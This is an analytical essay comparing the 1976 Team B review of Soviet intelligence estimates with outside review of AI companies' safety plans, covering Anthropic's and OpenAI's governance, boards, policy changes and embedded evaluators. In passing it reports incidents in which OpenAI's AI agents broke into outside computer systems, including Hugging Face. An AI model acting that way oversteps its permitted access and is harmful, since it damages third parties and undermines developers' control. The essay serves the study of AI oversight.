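# Reviewing an AI company's safety plan: where the methods used on intelligence estimates break down

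## An intelligence estimate and a company safety plan as things to review

An intelligence estimate is a government's written judgement about a foreign power's capabilities or intentions. Governments act on these estimates, and some estimates turn out badly wrong, so governments have occasionally asked outsiders to challenge them. The best-known challenge is the Team B exercise of 1976, in which three panels of outside experts used the same secret evidence as American intelligence analysts to write rival judgements about Soviet nuclear forces. Intelligence officials call this technique competitive analysis.

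The companies that build the most capable AI systems now write their own judgements about whether those systems are safe enough to train, use and sell. Some people who want outsiders to check these judgements cite the intelligence reviews as a model. How well those reviews serve as a model depends on how similar the two kinds of document are, and on several things that the reviewers of 1976 had and could largely take for granted.

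### What an estimate is and who writes it

The formal American intelligence estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which no single agency writes. In the 1970s the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and also headed the intelligence agencies as a group, issued each NIE in his own name after a board of agency chiefs had considered it. The source notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, an official list of declassified papers, identify the contributors to the 1974 estimate of Soviet nuclear forces: the CIA, the intelligence arms of the State and Defense Departments and of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the Atomic Energy Commission. Every member of the board concurred except the FBI and the Treasury, which abstained. On similar estimates, they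 explained that the subject was outside their jurisdiction.

The estimates went to a small number of powerful readers. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, his account of leading one of the 1976 panels, wrote that the yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces went to select officials with a "need to know" and came out towards the end of the year, in time for the new defence budget. Admiral George Anderson chaired the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, scientists and former officials who advised the President on the quality of intelligence. Anderson (1975), in *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, wrote that National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) guided the Defense Department on force levels and research, that they should serve Congress when it voted money, and that some of them underlay American positions in arms talks.

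Estimates also carry their own disagreements. Gary Hart, a member of the Senate committee that later examined Team B, pointed out in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that the departments taking part could dissent from all or part of an estimate, and frequently did. His colleague Malcolm Wallop was less impressed. For years, he wrote, the dissents had sat in "little footnotes", and only recently had dissenters won the privilege of setting out their views in parallel text. Even a footnote tells the reader which agency disagrees and on what point, though, and nobody has to commission a review to find out. (Congress wrote a duty of alternative analysis into law much later, in 2004.)

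### What a safety plan is

A safety plan is a developer's written case that its AI is safe enough, usually spread over several documents. The safety framework is the standing policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports the tests the developer ran on it. A risk report is a periodic statement of how dangerous the developer's current models are and why the developer thinks the risk is acceptable.

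Frameworks rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which something must change. The Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in spring 2025, had one for research, which a model would cross if it could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to a specified standard of security. It also had to identify, in a written argument, the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers never intended, and explain how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

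Someone reviewing a claim that a model falls short of this threshold has several things to check. The threshold may be set in the wrong place. The tests may miss a model that has crossed it, or the company may have read ambiguous results in its own favour. If the model has crossed the threshold, the safeguards may be written down but not in place.

### The Team B exercise as a procedure

On 8 August 1975 the advisory board met President Gerald Ford, and Anderson handed him the letter. The board called the 1974 estimate seriously misleading and complacent. The drafters had judged it extremely unlikely that within ten years the Soviets would believe they could launch an attack that would prevent devastating American retaliation. In Anderson's view they stated this as if it were fact, though the evidence was conflicting, often flimsy and in places absent. He also complained that they had averaged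 the best and worst cases for the accuracy of Soviet missiles when the data could support either. His first suggestion was to have separate teams compete in analysing the questions that mattered most to decision-makers.

According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Ford doubted that the agencies could produce a competitive judgement in-house. Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, answered that no one outside had the knowledge. Edwin Land, a board member and the inventor of the Polaroid camera, replied that some outsiders had had access for years. Ford told the board to draft a directive.

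William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted a proposal he received in September for an experiment on two topics, missile accuracy and Soviet methods of hunting submarines. He replied in a letter to Ford on 21 November, which his deputy for the estimates circulated to the agency chiefs (Carver 1975, *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*). Colby argued that the estimates already drew on all the government's information and on outside experts, and that he could hardly see how an ad hoc group would be more thorough. He granted that such a group could produce sharply drawn scenarios of what the Soviets might do, but said intelligence officers also had to say which unpleasant things were unlikely. He proposed that the board first read the new estimate, which was about to appear. The agency chiefs had endorsed the letter unanimously.

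Colby had an institution to defend, but the point about likelihood is sound and applies to AI too. A reviewer asked to find ways a system could cause harm will find some, and someone still has to judge how likely each one is.

The board read the new estimate, found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976, this time recommending that the Director himself take charge of the experiment. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby as Director, agreed. Pipes dated the agreement to June, and the Senate committee wrote that the two sides had worked out ground rules by June. The State Department's editors date it to 26 May, when Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK" on a note asking his permission to send the draft rules to the board.

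Those rules survive in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, which Anderson's successor, Cherne, sent to Bush. The letter sets out twelve of them, based on a draft from Bush's own staff. In substance, they were as follows.

1. The Director picks three issues, in consultation with the national security adviser.
2. For each issue he selects a "B Team", in consultation with the board's committee on estimates. Members must be experts, must hold or be able to get security clearances, and must have no part in producing the official estimate.
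3. Each B Team sees everything the government holds on its issue, the same body of data that the official drafters (the "A Team") have. It also keeps to the A Team's schedule.
4. The teams exchange finished drafts and then meet to defend them before equals. Cherne stressed that nobody should aim at compromise or consensus.
5. Each side may revise its draft, and each writes comments on the other's.
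6. The board of agency chiefs studies and discusses the whole package.
7. The Director issues the estimate as usual. The B Team papers go with it to selected readers in a separate volume, together with both sides' comments.
8. A panel of senior readers, civilian and military, reviews the experiment.

Two of the panels examined technical questions, namely the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet defences against low-flying bombers. The third, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B", examined Soviet strategic objectives. Minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that it first met on 18 August. (Pipes later gave the date as 25 August, which was its second meeting.) Its members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief", which fitted the instructions Pipes recalled. He had asked whether the panel should judge between views or argue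 for one, and was told that it should make as strong a case as it could if it disagreed with the official estimate.

The panel seems to have received the equal access it was promised. A CIA liaison officer gave the members the A Team's data and anything else they requested, although they had to read the most sensitive papers at CIA headquarters. Pipes found the staff there polite but hostile.

Once the first drafts were ready, the two sides met formally three times. The Senate committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions and judged those two panels clearly constructive. The meeting on Soviet objectives went worse. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to argue with eminent men, and Mitchell (2006), in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, quotes the CIA official Sidney Graybeal comparing the meeting to a high-school team playing a professional football team.

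A government list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates Team B's report to 1 December 1976 and the official estimate to 21 December. The chief complaint of Team B (1976) was "mirror-imaging": the official drafters had assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did, as mutual suicide that only made sense as a threat. Team B held that Soviet leaders meant to be able to fight and win such a war. Both teams had produced written work, and the agency chiefs heard both before considering the estimate. According to a CIA memo of 12 January, *Status of the A Team* (1977), the A Team was still writing its comments on the B Team's report, and the panel of senior readers had yet to meet. Ford left office eight days later, and his successor, Jimmy Carter, abolished the advisory board.

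The Senate committee's report of February 1978 examined the procedure and deliberately left aside which team had been right about the Soviet Union. The committee held that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and desirable, that the B Teams had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical matters, and that some of their advice on writing estimates was useful. But it found that the objectives panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to parts of the new one, as agreed. It also found that the panel had been monitored fairly loosely and that details had leaked to the press in garbled and one-sided form. The committee held that the panel's members came from one segment of opinion and that this predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that testing the official view required people who doubted it. The committee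 recommended continuing outside critiques, but with broadly representative groups and closer supervision by whoever commissions them.

Wallop thought the whole approach was mistaken. He wrote that nobody can grade two rival arguments without asking which is true. He listed past estimates that had understated Soviet ambitions. The drafters had first said the Soviets would not build as many missiles as the United States, and then that they would not go far beyond the American number. The challengers made large errors too, in the opposite direction. Mitchell reports that their panel expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number that year was 235. A well-run procedure would not have guaranteed either side the right answer, but it could force each to show its evidence, and on the technical questions it apparently did.

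### What the exercise took for granted

Cherne mentioned clearances and a schedule in passing. He had no reason to mention most of what made his rules workable, because the reviewers, the people whose work they reviewed, and the readers all belonged to one government or could get its permission to take part.

| What the procedure relied on | What supplied it in 1976 | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
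| A common superior | The President stood above the advisory board, the Director and the agencies | Colby could still put the exercise off in 1975. It went ahead under a Director who agreed to it |
| Reviewers whom the reviewed body does not pay | Members of the objectives panel had careers elsewhere, in universities, the armed forces or other parts of government | Loosely. Minutes in the files of the CIA show travel money going through SRI, a research institute, and the CIA provided offices and a liaison officer |
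| Security clearances | The government could vet outsiders and then show them its secrets | Access worked. But the CIA could refuse candidates, and Pipes lost one for want of a clearance. Details leaked all the same, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could not establish who was responsible |
| A tolerable timetable | The estimate came out once a year and looked about ten years ahead | Barely. The objectives panel had fifteen weeks from first meeting to report, with most members working part-time. The air-defence panel said it had more data than it could evaluate |
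| Official authority | The advisory board held a presidential mandate to review intelligence, and the Director was bound by agreement to forward the B Team papers | The agency chiefs heard both sides. The final review was still outstanding days before the administration changed |

A reviewer could adopt Cherne's twelve rules word for word for an AI company and still have none of the things in the left-hand column. The rules would read well, but without those things they would have no support.

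### The author of a safety plan controls the facts

Colby wrote in his 1975 letter that intelligence estimates deal by definition with the capabilities and intentions of foreign powers. That definition matters more here than it did then. Comparing foreign capabilities and intentions with American capabilities was a separate job, which officials called net assessment, and the drafters of an NIE were not supposed to do it. Part of the board's complaint was that they had. Anderson wanted net assessments to have their own critique, from a body with an appropriate degree of independence.

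A safety plan falls entirely on the far side of Colby's line, because the company is assessing its own product, safeguards and future conduct. In 1976 nobody on either team could alter a Soviet missile. The evidence was poor, but it was equally poor for everyone, and once the B Teams had the files they were roughly level with the official drafters. An AI company controls both the evidence and the model being assessed. It decides which tests to run, how hard testers should push a model to show what it can do, and which results to write up, and it can retrain the model the week after. Even a reviewer with access to all the company's files sees only the results of tests the company chose to run, which may differ greatly from the tests the reviewer would have wanted.

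Anthropic's research threshold is based on the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. An outsider can argue about whether a model does that work, but has to rely on Anthropic even to learn what the work consists of.

Unlike an estimate of Soviet forces, a safety plan also contains promises. A company that promises to guard its model's weights to a certain standard may meet that standard during the review and fall short of it afterwards. Reviewing the text once, as the B Teams did, would miss this.

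Someone reviewing a safety plan could, in principle, have much better evidence than Team B saw, because a company can repeat a test on request, change the conditions and have the reviewer in the room. According to Anderson, uncertainties about Soviet missile accuracy had puzzled analysts for six years, and none of those analysts could ask Moscow to fly another missile while they watched. But the reviewer's access depends on whether the company allows it. In 1976, what the Soviets would allow played no part in the choice of procedure.

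### The company earns money if the answer is "safe"

A company that finds its model safe can sell it, but finding it unsafe means delay, extra expense or a product it cannot release. The company also has reasons to avoid wrongly judging a model safe, such as lawsuits and lost customers. But the revenue comes before those losses, and much of the harm from a mistake could fall on other people.

The people who wrote intelligence estimates in 1975 and 1976 also had a stake in their conclusions. The armed services helped to write estimates on which their own weapons budgets depended, and Hart said that this one estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. When Kissinger asked the advisory board how far the judgements were a product of service bias, John Foster, a physicist on the board, answered "Strongly". Kissinger added that the agencies had a vested interest in supporting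 their previous judgements. Some members of Team B suspected the opposite bias. They thought that civilian agencies controlled the wording of the estimates and, out of rivalry, toned down the pessimism of the military ones. Team B also thought that the drafters sometimes played down the Soviet build-up with détente and the arms talks in mind.

The US Navy is the closest parallel here to an AI company. The 1974 estimate judged that American missile submarines would be safe from Soviet detection for the next ten years. That was a judgement about Soviet technology, but it was also a favourable judgement of the Navy's own submarines. Foster told Ford that the Navy did not want information on anti-submarine warfare to reach the intelligence agencies. He was a critic making a case, so his remark is weak evidence of what the Navy did. If he was right, though, the Navy, a public body, was withholding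 facts that might have counted against its own programme, which is what one would worry about a company doing.

The correction was also flawed. Mitchell describes how Team B found no Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and treated the lack of evidence as a sign that one might exist. A reviewer who distrusts an author with a stake in the conclusion can end up setting a standard that no evidence could meet. An AI company could fairly object to a review that held it to such a standard.

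Money and self-interest were present in both cases, but within the government the interests conflicted. An estimate of a larger Soviet threat helped a service that wanted new bombers, while an estimate of a smaller one helped officials who wanted a treaty. Each agency had its own analysts, a seat on the board and the right to put a dissent in the text. This didn't make the estimates neutral, but a biased judgement had a fair chance of reaching someone with both a reason and a way to contest it.

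A company's departments mostly depend on the same revenue. Its safety staff may well want a stricter answer than its sales staff, and some may argue for one forcefully internally, but they answer to the same executives and have no customary right to publish their disagreement in a system card or risk report. Team B added one more opponent to a system that already had several, while the outside reviewer of a safety plan may be the only one whose objections reach the reader.

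## Finding someone who can order the review and must act on it

Outside reviewers can write down what they find, but they need someone with authority over the company to make its staff talk to them or to hold back a model's release. It isn't obvious who that should be.

### What a chain of command does for a review

In government, officials in the chain of command order staff to cooperate with a review, settle disputes between the reviewers and the people whose work they are reviewing, and decide what to do about the findings.

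In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence, George H. W. Bush, did the first two. CIA staff who disliked Team B gave it the files anyway because he had agreed to the exercise, and he made the final decision on its topics and members.

The readers of the estimate, chiefly the President and the Defense Department, would decide what to do about the finding. They had not written the estimate, so if Team B persuaded them, they could act without admitting a mistake of their own. They also did not need the Director's permission.

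An AI company writes its own safety plan and then uses it to decide whether to release a model. A reviewer who finds the plan wrong is therefore asking the company that wrote it to act on the criticism and accept the consequences. But some people in the company are further removed from the writing of the plan than others. A commissioner needs to know what each candidate can order, whom it answers to and whether it can delay a release.

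### The chief executive

The chief executive is best placed to make staff cooperate. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access close to an employee's. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company told its employees to share information with METR, apart from listed categories such as the designs of its models. Without that instruction, a reviewer could have spent months asking staff for information and still received less.

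Management can also discourage staff from working with outside experts. The same article describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking to an outside researcher. OpenAI said that they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The three dispute this, and say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month earlier. They addressed the letter to three bodies with oversight duties at OpenAI, so even recent insiders apparently did not think there was one obvious place to take the matter.

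OpenAI's terms for its first embedded reviewers, announced in November 2026, raise the same problem of who settles disputes. Under the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four organisations taking part, reviewers approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that reviewers can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so in public. OpenAI therefore rules on any such dispute while being a party to it, and Apollo's only recourse is to tell its readers.

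A chief executive can delay a release, and there is some evidence that one has. In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied to a list of criticisms, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the reply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. He thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. This is his account of his own company, but the delay is real and probably cost money.

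When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amodei went further. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. He may well mean it, but a reviewer has no way to invoke the promise, because Amodei decides how much confidence is enough. The company's financial commitments also give him a reason not to delay. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its committed purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a short delay but perhaps not a long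 one.

### Directors, trustees and shareholders

Chief executives answer to a board of directors, which can replace them. A board can therefore order almost anything, including a review or a delay, if enough of its members want it.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that directors of such a company may weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that some decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Its directors could therefore vote for a costly delay and justify it to an angry shareholder, though the legal form doesn't specify when they should.

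The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects directors to four of the seven board seats. When all the seats are filled, outside appointees have the majority a reviewer would want. But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, went through the company's charter in early October, before the listing, and found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Directors don't always vote with whoever appointed them, but if these had split that way over a release, Dario Amodei would have decided, because the chief executive breaks ties.

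The board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither manages Anthropic, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that is used to waiting for a regulator's approval. This makes the committee a sensible place to send a report. Before relying on it, a commissioner should ask for its charter and find out whether the committee can hold back a model or only advise the full board. (Such committees may become common, since the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for one.)

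The trust itself is further from the decision, because it cannot order anyone at Anthropic to do anything. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says that, according to the prospectus, the trust can elect and remove directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. This limit was deliberate from early on. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that, according to a spokesperson, the trust could not remove any employee, even once it chose most of the board. Anthropic says the trustees' other role is to advise the board and management. To delay a release over management's objections, trustees would therefore have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and hope the replacements acted in time.

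The trustees choose their own successors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The charter that loops examined had no provision for overruling the trust, and loops inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. A reviewer who plans to rely on the trustees should ask to see that agreement.

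Ordinary shareholders can do very little to force a review. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that buyers of the public shares have 49.9% of the vote on general matters, and a company belonging to the seven founders has the other 50.1%. A majority of the founders directs that company's vote, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders. People who have just bought shares are also unlikely to support a review that might delay a product. Investors can still exert influence without a formal vote, as they did in 2023 when they pressed OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman.

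### OpenAI's board in November 2023 and since

At that time a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On paper, the board was about as independent as a reviewer could be. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then put pressure on the board, as did venture capitalists and the company's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again. Two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

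The directors lost because the company could not run without its staff or its investors' money, and both staff and investors stood to lose a great deal if it collapsed. Nobody had shown that the directors lacked the power to do what they did.

The case is an imperfect test for safety reviews. The directors were dismissing a person, which is far more drastic than holding a model back for two months, and they had no outside report to cite. A board with a specific written finding might have kept the support of more staff, but that is a guess, and it could easily be wrong if the finding threatened the value of the staff's shares.

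Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. If Israel was right, it is largely because the trustees are one step removed from the chief executive, which also makes them less useful to a reviewer who needs something stopped this month.

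OpenAI has since changed its structure, under an agreement it reached in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation that can sell shares to the public. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign group's hostile assessment of the first year, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. If the Foundation overruled the company, those nine would be overruling a board they sit on. In that respect the nonprofit is now closer to the business than it was in 2023.

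The agreement did give OpenAI a deadline for meeting an obligation to an outsider, which Anthropic's structure lacks. The memorandum with California required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director with no seat on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping AI systems under human control, about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners called this the bare minimum. They may be right about the motive, but the state got the specific change it required, on time.

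Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee, which is probably the best candidate at either company to receive a reviewer's report. He and the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, are the only two directors who sit on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business. According to the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026), the committee makes the final decision on releasing new models, including the Astra model that OpenAI deployed in September 2026. If so, it can delay a release.

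The committee's independence in practice is harder to judge. The same report says that Kolter had made no public comment on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and that the company did not answer questions about his position. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by verifiable behaviour and results. By that standard, outsiders would need to know what the committee has refused to approve.

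The committee also needs staff to explain what a finding means. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, management can reorganise an internal team that a reviewer relies on to receive and explain findings.

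### The company also writes the standard

Even if a reviewer finds a willing recipient who can delay a release, the reviewer will still be judging the model against a standard that the company wrote and can rewrite.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pledged that the company would stop if a model's capabilities got ahead of the required safeguards, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Under that pledge, a reviewer who showed that the safeguards were behind would also have shown that a pause was due.

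On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it did so because competition had intensified and the industry lacked effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and says the new version adds measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

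The change fits a view that Amodei has defended at length. He argues that a company does most to raise safety standards across the industry when it is at the frontier and its rivals feel they have to match it. On that view, a company that stopped alone would lose its influence while others carried on. The argument has some merit, because the world may be no safer if one cautious developer pauses and three less cautious ones do not.

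Critics answered that the pledge was meant for exactly this situation, since a promise to pause requires no sacrifice until competitors are close behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't.

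Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, listed the change among the criticisms Amodei replied to. He also objected that Anthropic had supplemented the policy with a second, weaker document that set no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, so the pledge was never unbreakable. That is a problem for a reviewer, even if the company's reasons for the change were good. A finding that would have required a pause in January 2026 no longer required one in March, and Anthropic could make the change without any outsider's consent. By contrast, the CIA could argue with Team B about Soviet bombers in 1976, but it had no say in what Congress had to do if there turned out to be more of them.

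### Governments needed a willing patron too

This account may make government look better than it is. A chain of command helps a review only if someone at the top wants one, and Team B went ahead only after a reluctant Director was succeeded by one who agreed. In a less famous case, the Director wanted the review and still did not get it.

American intelligence failed to warn that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel in October 1973. William Colby, who had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies must somehow build an automatic challenge to the consensus into their analysis. He ordered his staff to develop a regular system for using a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing judgement whether or not they agree with it. Interim recommendations that December called for the challenge to come from outside the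 intelligence agencies. A note in the papers predicted that everybody would want such a challenge but would quarrel over the details.

General Daniel Graham, a senior deputy to Colby, tried the idea at once by having one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of analysts who worked on China. A study of the idea then took most of 1974. The study team interviewed current and former managers of the offices that a devil's advocate would challenge, reasonably assuming that nothing would work without them.

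The managers were mostly against it. Some said the deadlines were too tight. Others thought that a person playing a part drifts towards extreme positions, and that colleagues discount the arguments because they know it is a part. Many held that analysts should work out their disagreements early, among themselves. One asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion that the agencies had no reason to think correct. These are serious objections, and anyone planning to challenge a safety plan will meet versions of them. The study also noted that the options managers found most acceptable were generally those least likely to have any real effect.

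George Carver, Colby's deputy for the estimates, was harsher. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he agreed that the problem was real, but wrote that assuming the majority to be invariably wrong showed a disquieting lack of confidence in the analysts. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham, sent Colby a compromise. The agencies would normally appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Carver, as deputy for the estimates, would decide when to appoint one.

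The surviving records show no decision by Colby, and nobody set up the system. By then, sixteen months had passed since the war. Colby had the authority to order the system, but he had left the design to people with reasons to prefer something weaker, and he did not insist. By contrast, two days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington in September 2001, a later Director, George Tenet, asked for a unit that would think unconventionally about the same evidence, and it existed within days.

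So the objection is largely right. A government hierarchy makes a review possible but doesn't guarantee it, and even a sympathetic chief may let it lapse. But government had more than one possible patron. Colby put off the competitive exercise in 1975, but the President's advisory board did not report to him and could ask again under his successor. A reviewer whom a chief executive turns down may be able to try a board committee, but its members have a duty to the same company. At OpenAI, the next possible patrons are the attorneys general, who have limited powers under one agreement, while at Anthropic it is hard to see who would come next.

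### What to settle before the review starts

A commissioner cannot create a President for an AI company, but can get three things in writing while the company still wants the review.

The report has to go to the chief executive, because nobody else can act as fast. It should go at the same time to a body that can delay a release and whose members do not run the business. At OpenAI that is the Safety and Security Committee, if it really has the power reported. At Anthropic it is the board's safety and risk committee, with copies to the trustees, who have little direct power but choose most of the directors. The agreement should also name a person outside the team under review who rules on disputes over access within a few days, and should let the reviewers publish any ruling that goes against them. Apollo has a limited version of this right, since it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm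 something.

The commissioner also has to decide how the company must reply. A useful reply says, for each finding, whether the company accepts it, what it will change or why it disagrees, and who made the decision. If the company releases a model while a serious finding is still open, someone with the power to stop the release should sign a statement acknowledging this and giving the reason. The agreement should specify, by date, which version of the safety framework the reviewers are using, and require the company to tell them of any change. Such a term would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, but a reviewer could have said in the same report what the old text would have required.

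Finally, a review of a safety plan needs a deadline for the reply to its findings. In the 1976 exercise, the official drafters' comments and the senior readers' review were both still unfinished days before the administration left office. The reply to any finding that bears on a release should be due before the release. For findings about models the company already uses internally, the reply should be due within a fixed number of days, since there may be no launch. If the reply does not arrive on time, the reviewers should be free to publish without it.

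## Choosing, paying and protecting reviewers whom the company can dismiss

The members of Team B had other careers, so if the CIA disliked their report, it could do little to them except not invite them back. An AI company that dislikes a report can also choose someone else to write the next one, but its reviewers have more to lose. Many of them work full-time at small organisations that do little else, and only a few companies build the models they want to study.

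### How a company can punish a reviewer

A company that wants to be rid of a reviewer is more likely to let the contract run out than to end it in the middle of a review, which would attract attention. OpenAI's first embedded reviews are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. The nonprofit Transluce will have six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the two sides intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second, broader study by METR of its monitoring systems, if the two can settle the scope. Both Transluce and METR may therefore be writing about OpenAI while negotiating with it over their next job, which could affect what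 they write even if nobody at OpenAI threatens them.

A company can also keep the contract but reduce the reviewer's access. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so any refusal will at least be public.

OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company with valuable secrets needs some screening, and the CIA screened Team B's candidates too. But if the company turns down a researcher who wrote a harsh report the year before, the researcher would find it very hard to show that the report was the reason.

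A company can also give the work to a rival reviewer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each of its four reviewers, including very different amounts of time and access. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some of the variation is reasonable, because the four are studying different things. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. Still, a company that negotiates separately with four reviewers soon learns which of them will accept the weakest terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a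 favourable auditor.

Finally, the company can discipline employees who talk to the reviewer. This may do the most damage, because reviewers rely on staff to tell them where to look and can't ask for a document they don't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

### Why refusing the fee is not enough

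Some reviewers try to protect themselves by taking no money from the companies they review. METR took none from OpenAI for its investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR could afford to refuse payment because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Transluce is also unpaid, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

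This removes the most obvious pressure, but METR still needs access to unreleased models and internal records for its most distinctive work. Only the developers can supply these, even to a reviewer with $71 million. If OpenAI shut METR out, METR could still test public models, as many others do. But it would probably find it harder to recruit and raise money, because people join METR and give to it partly because of its access.

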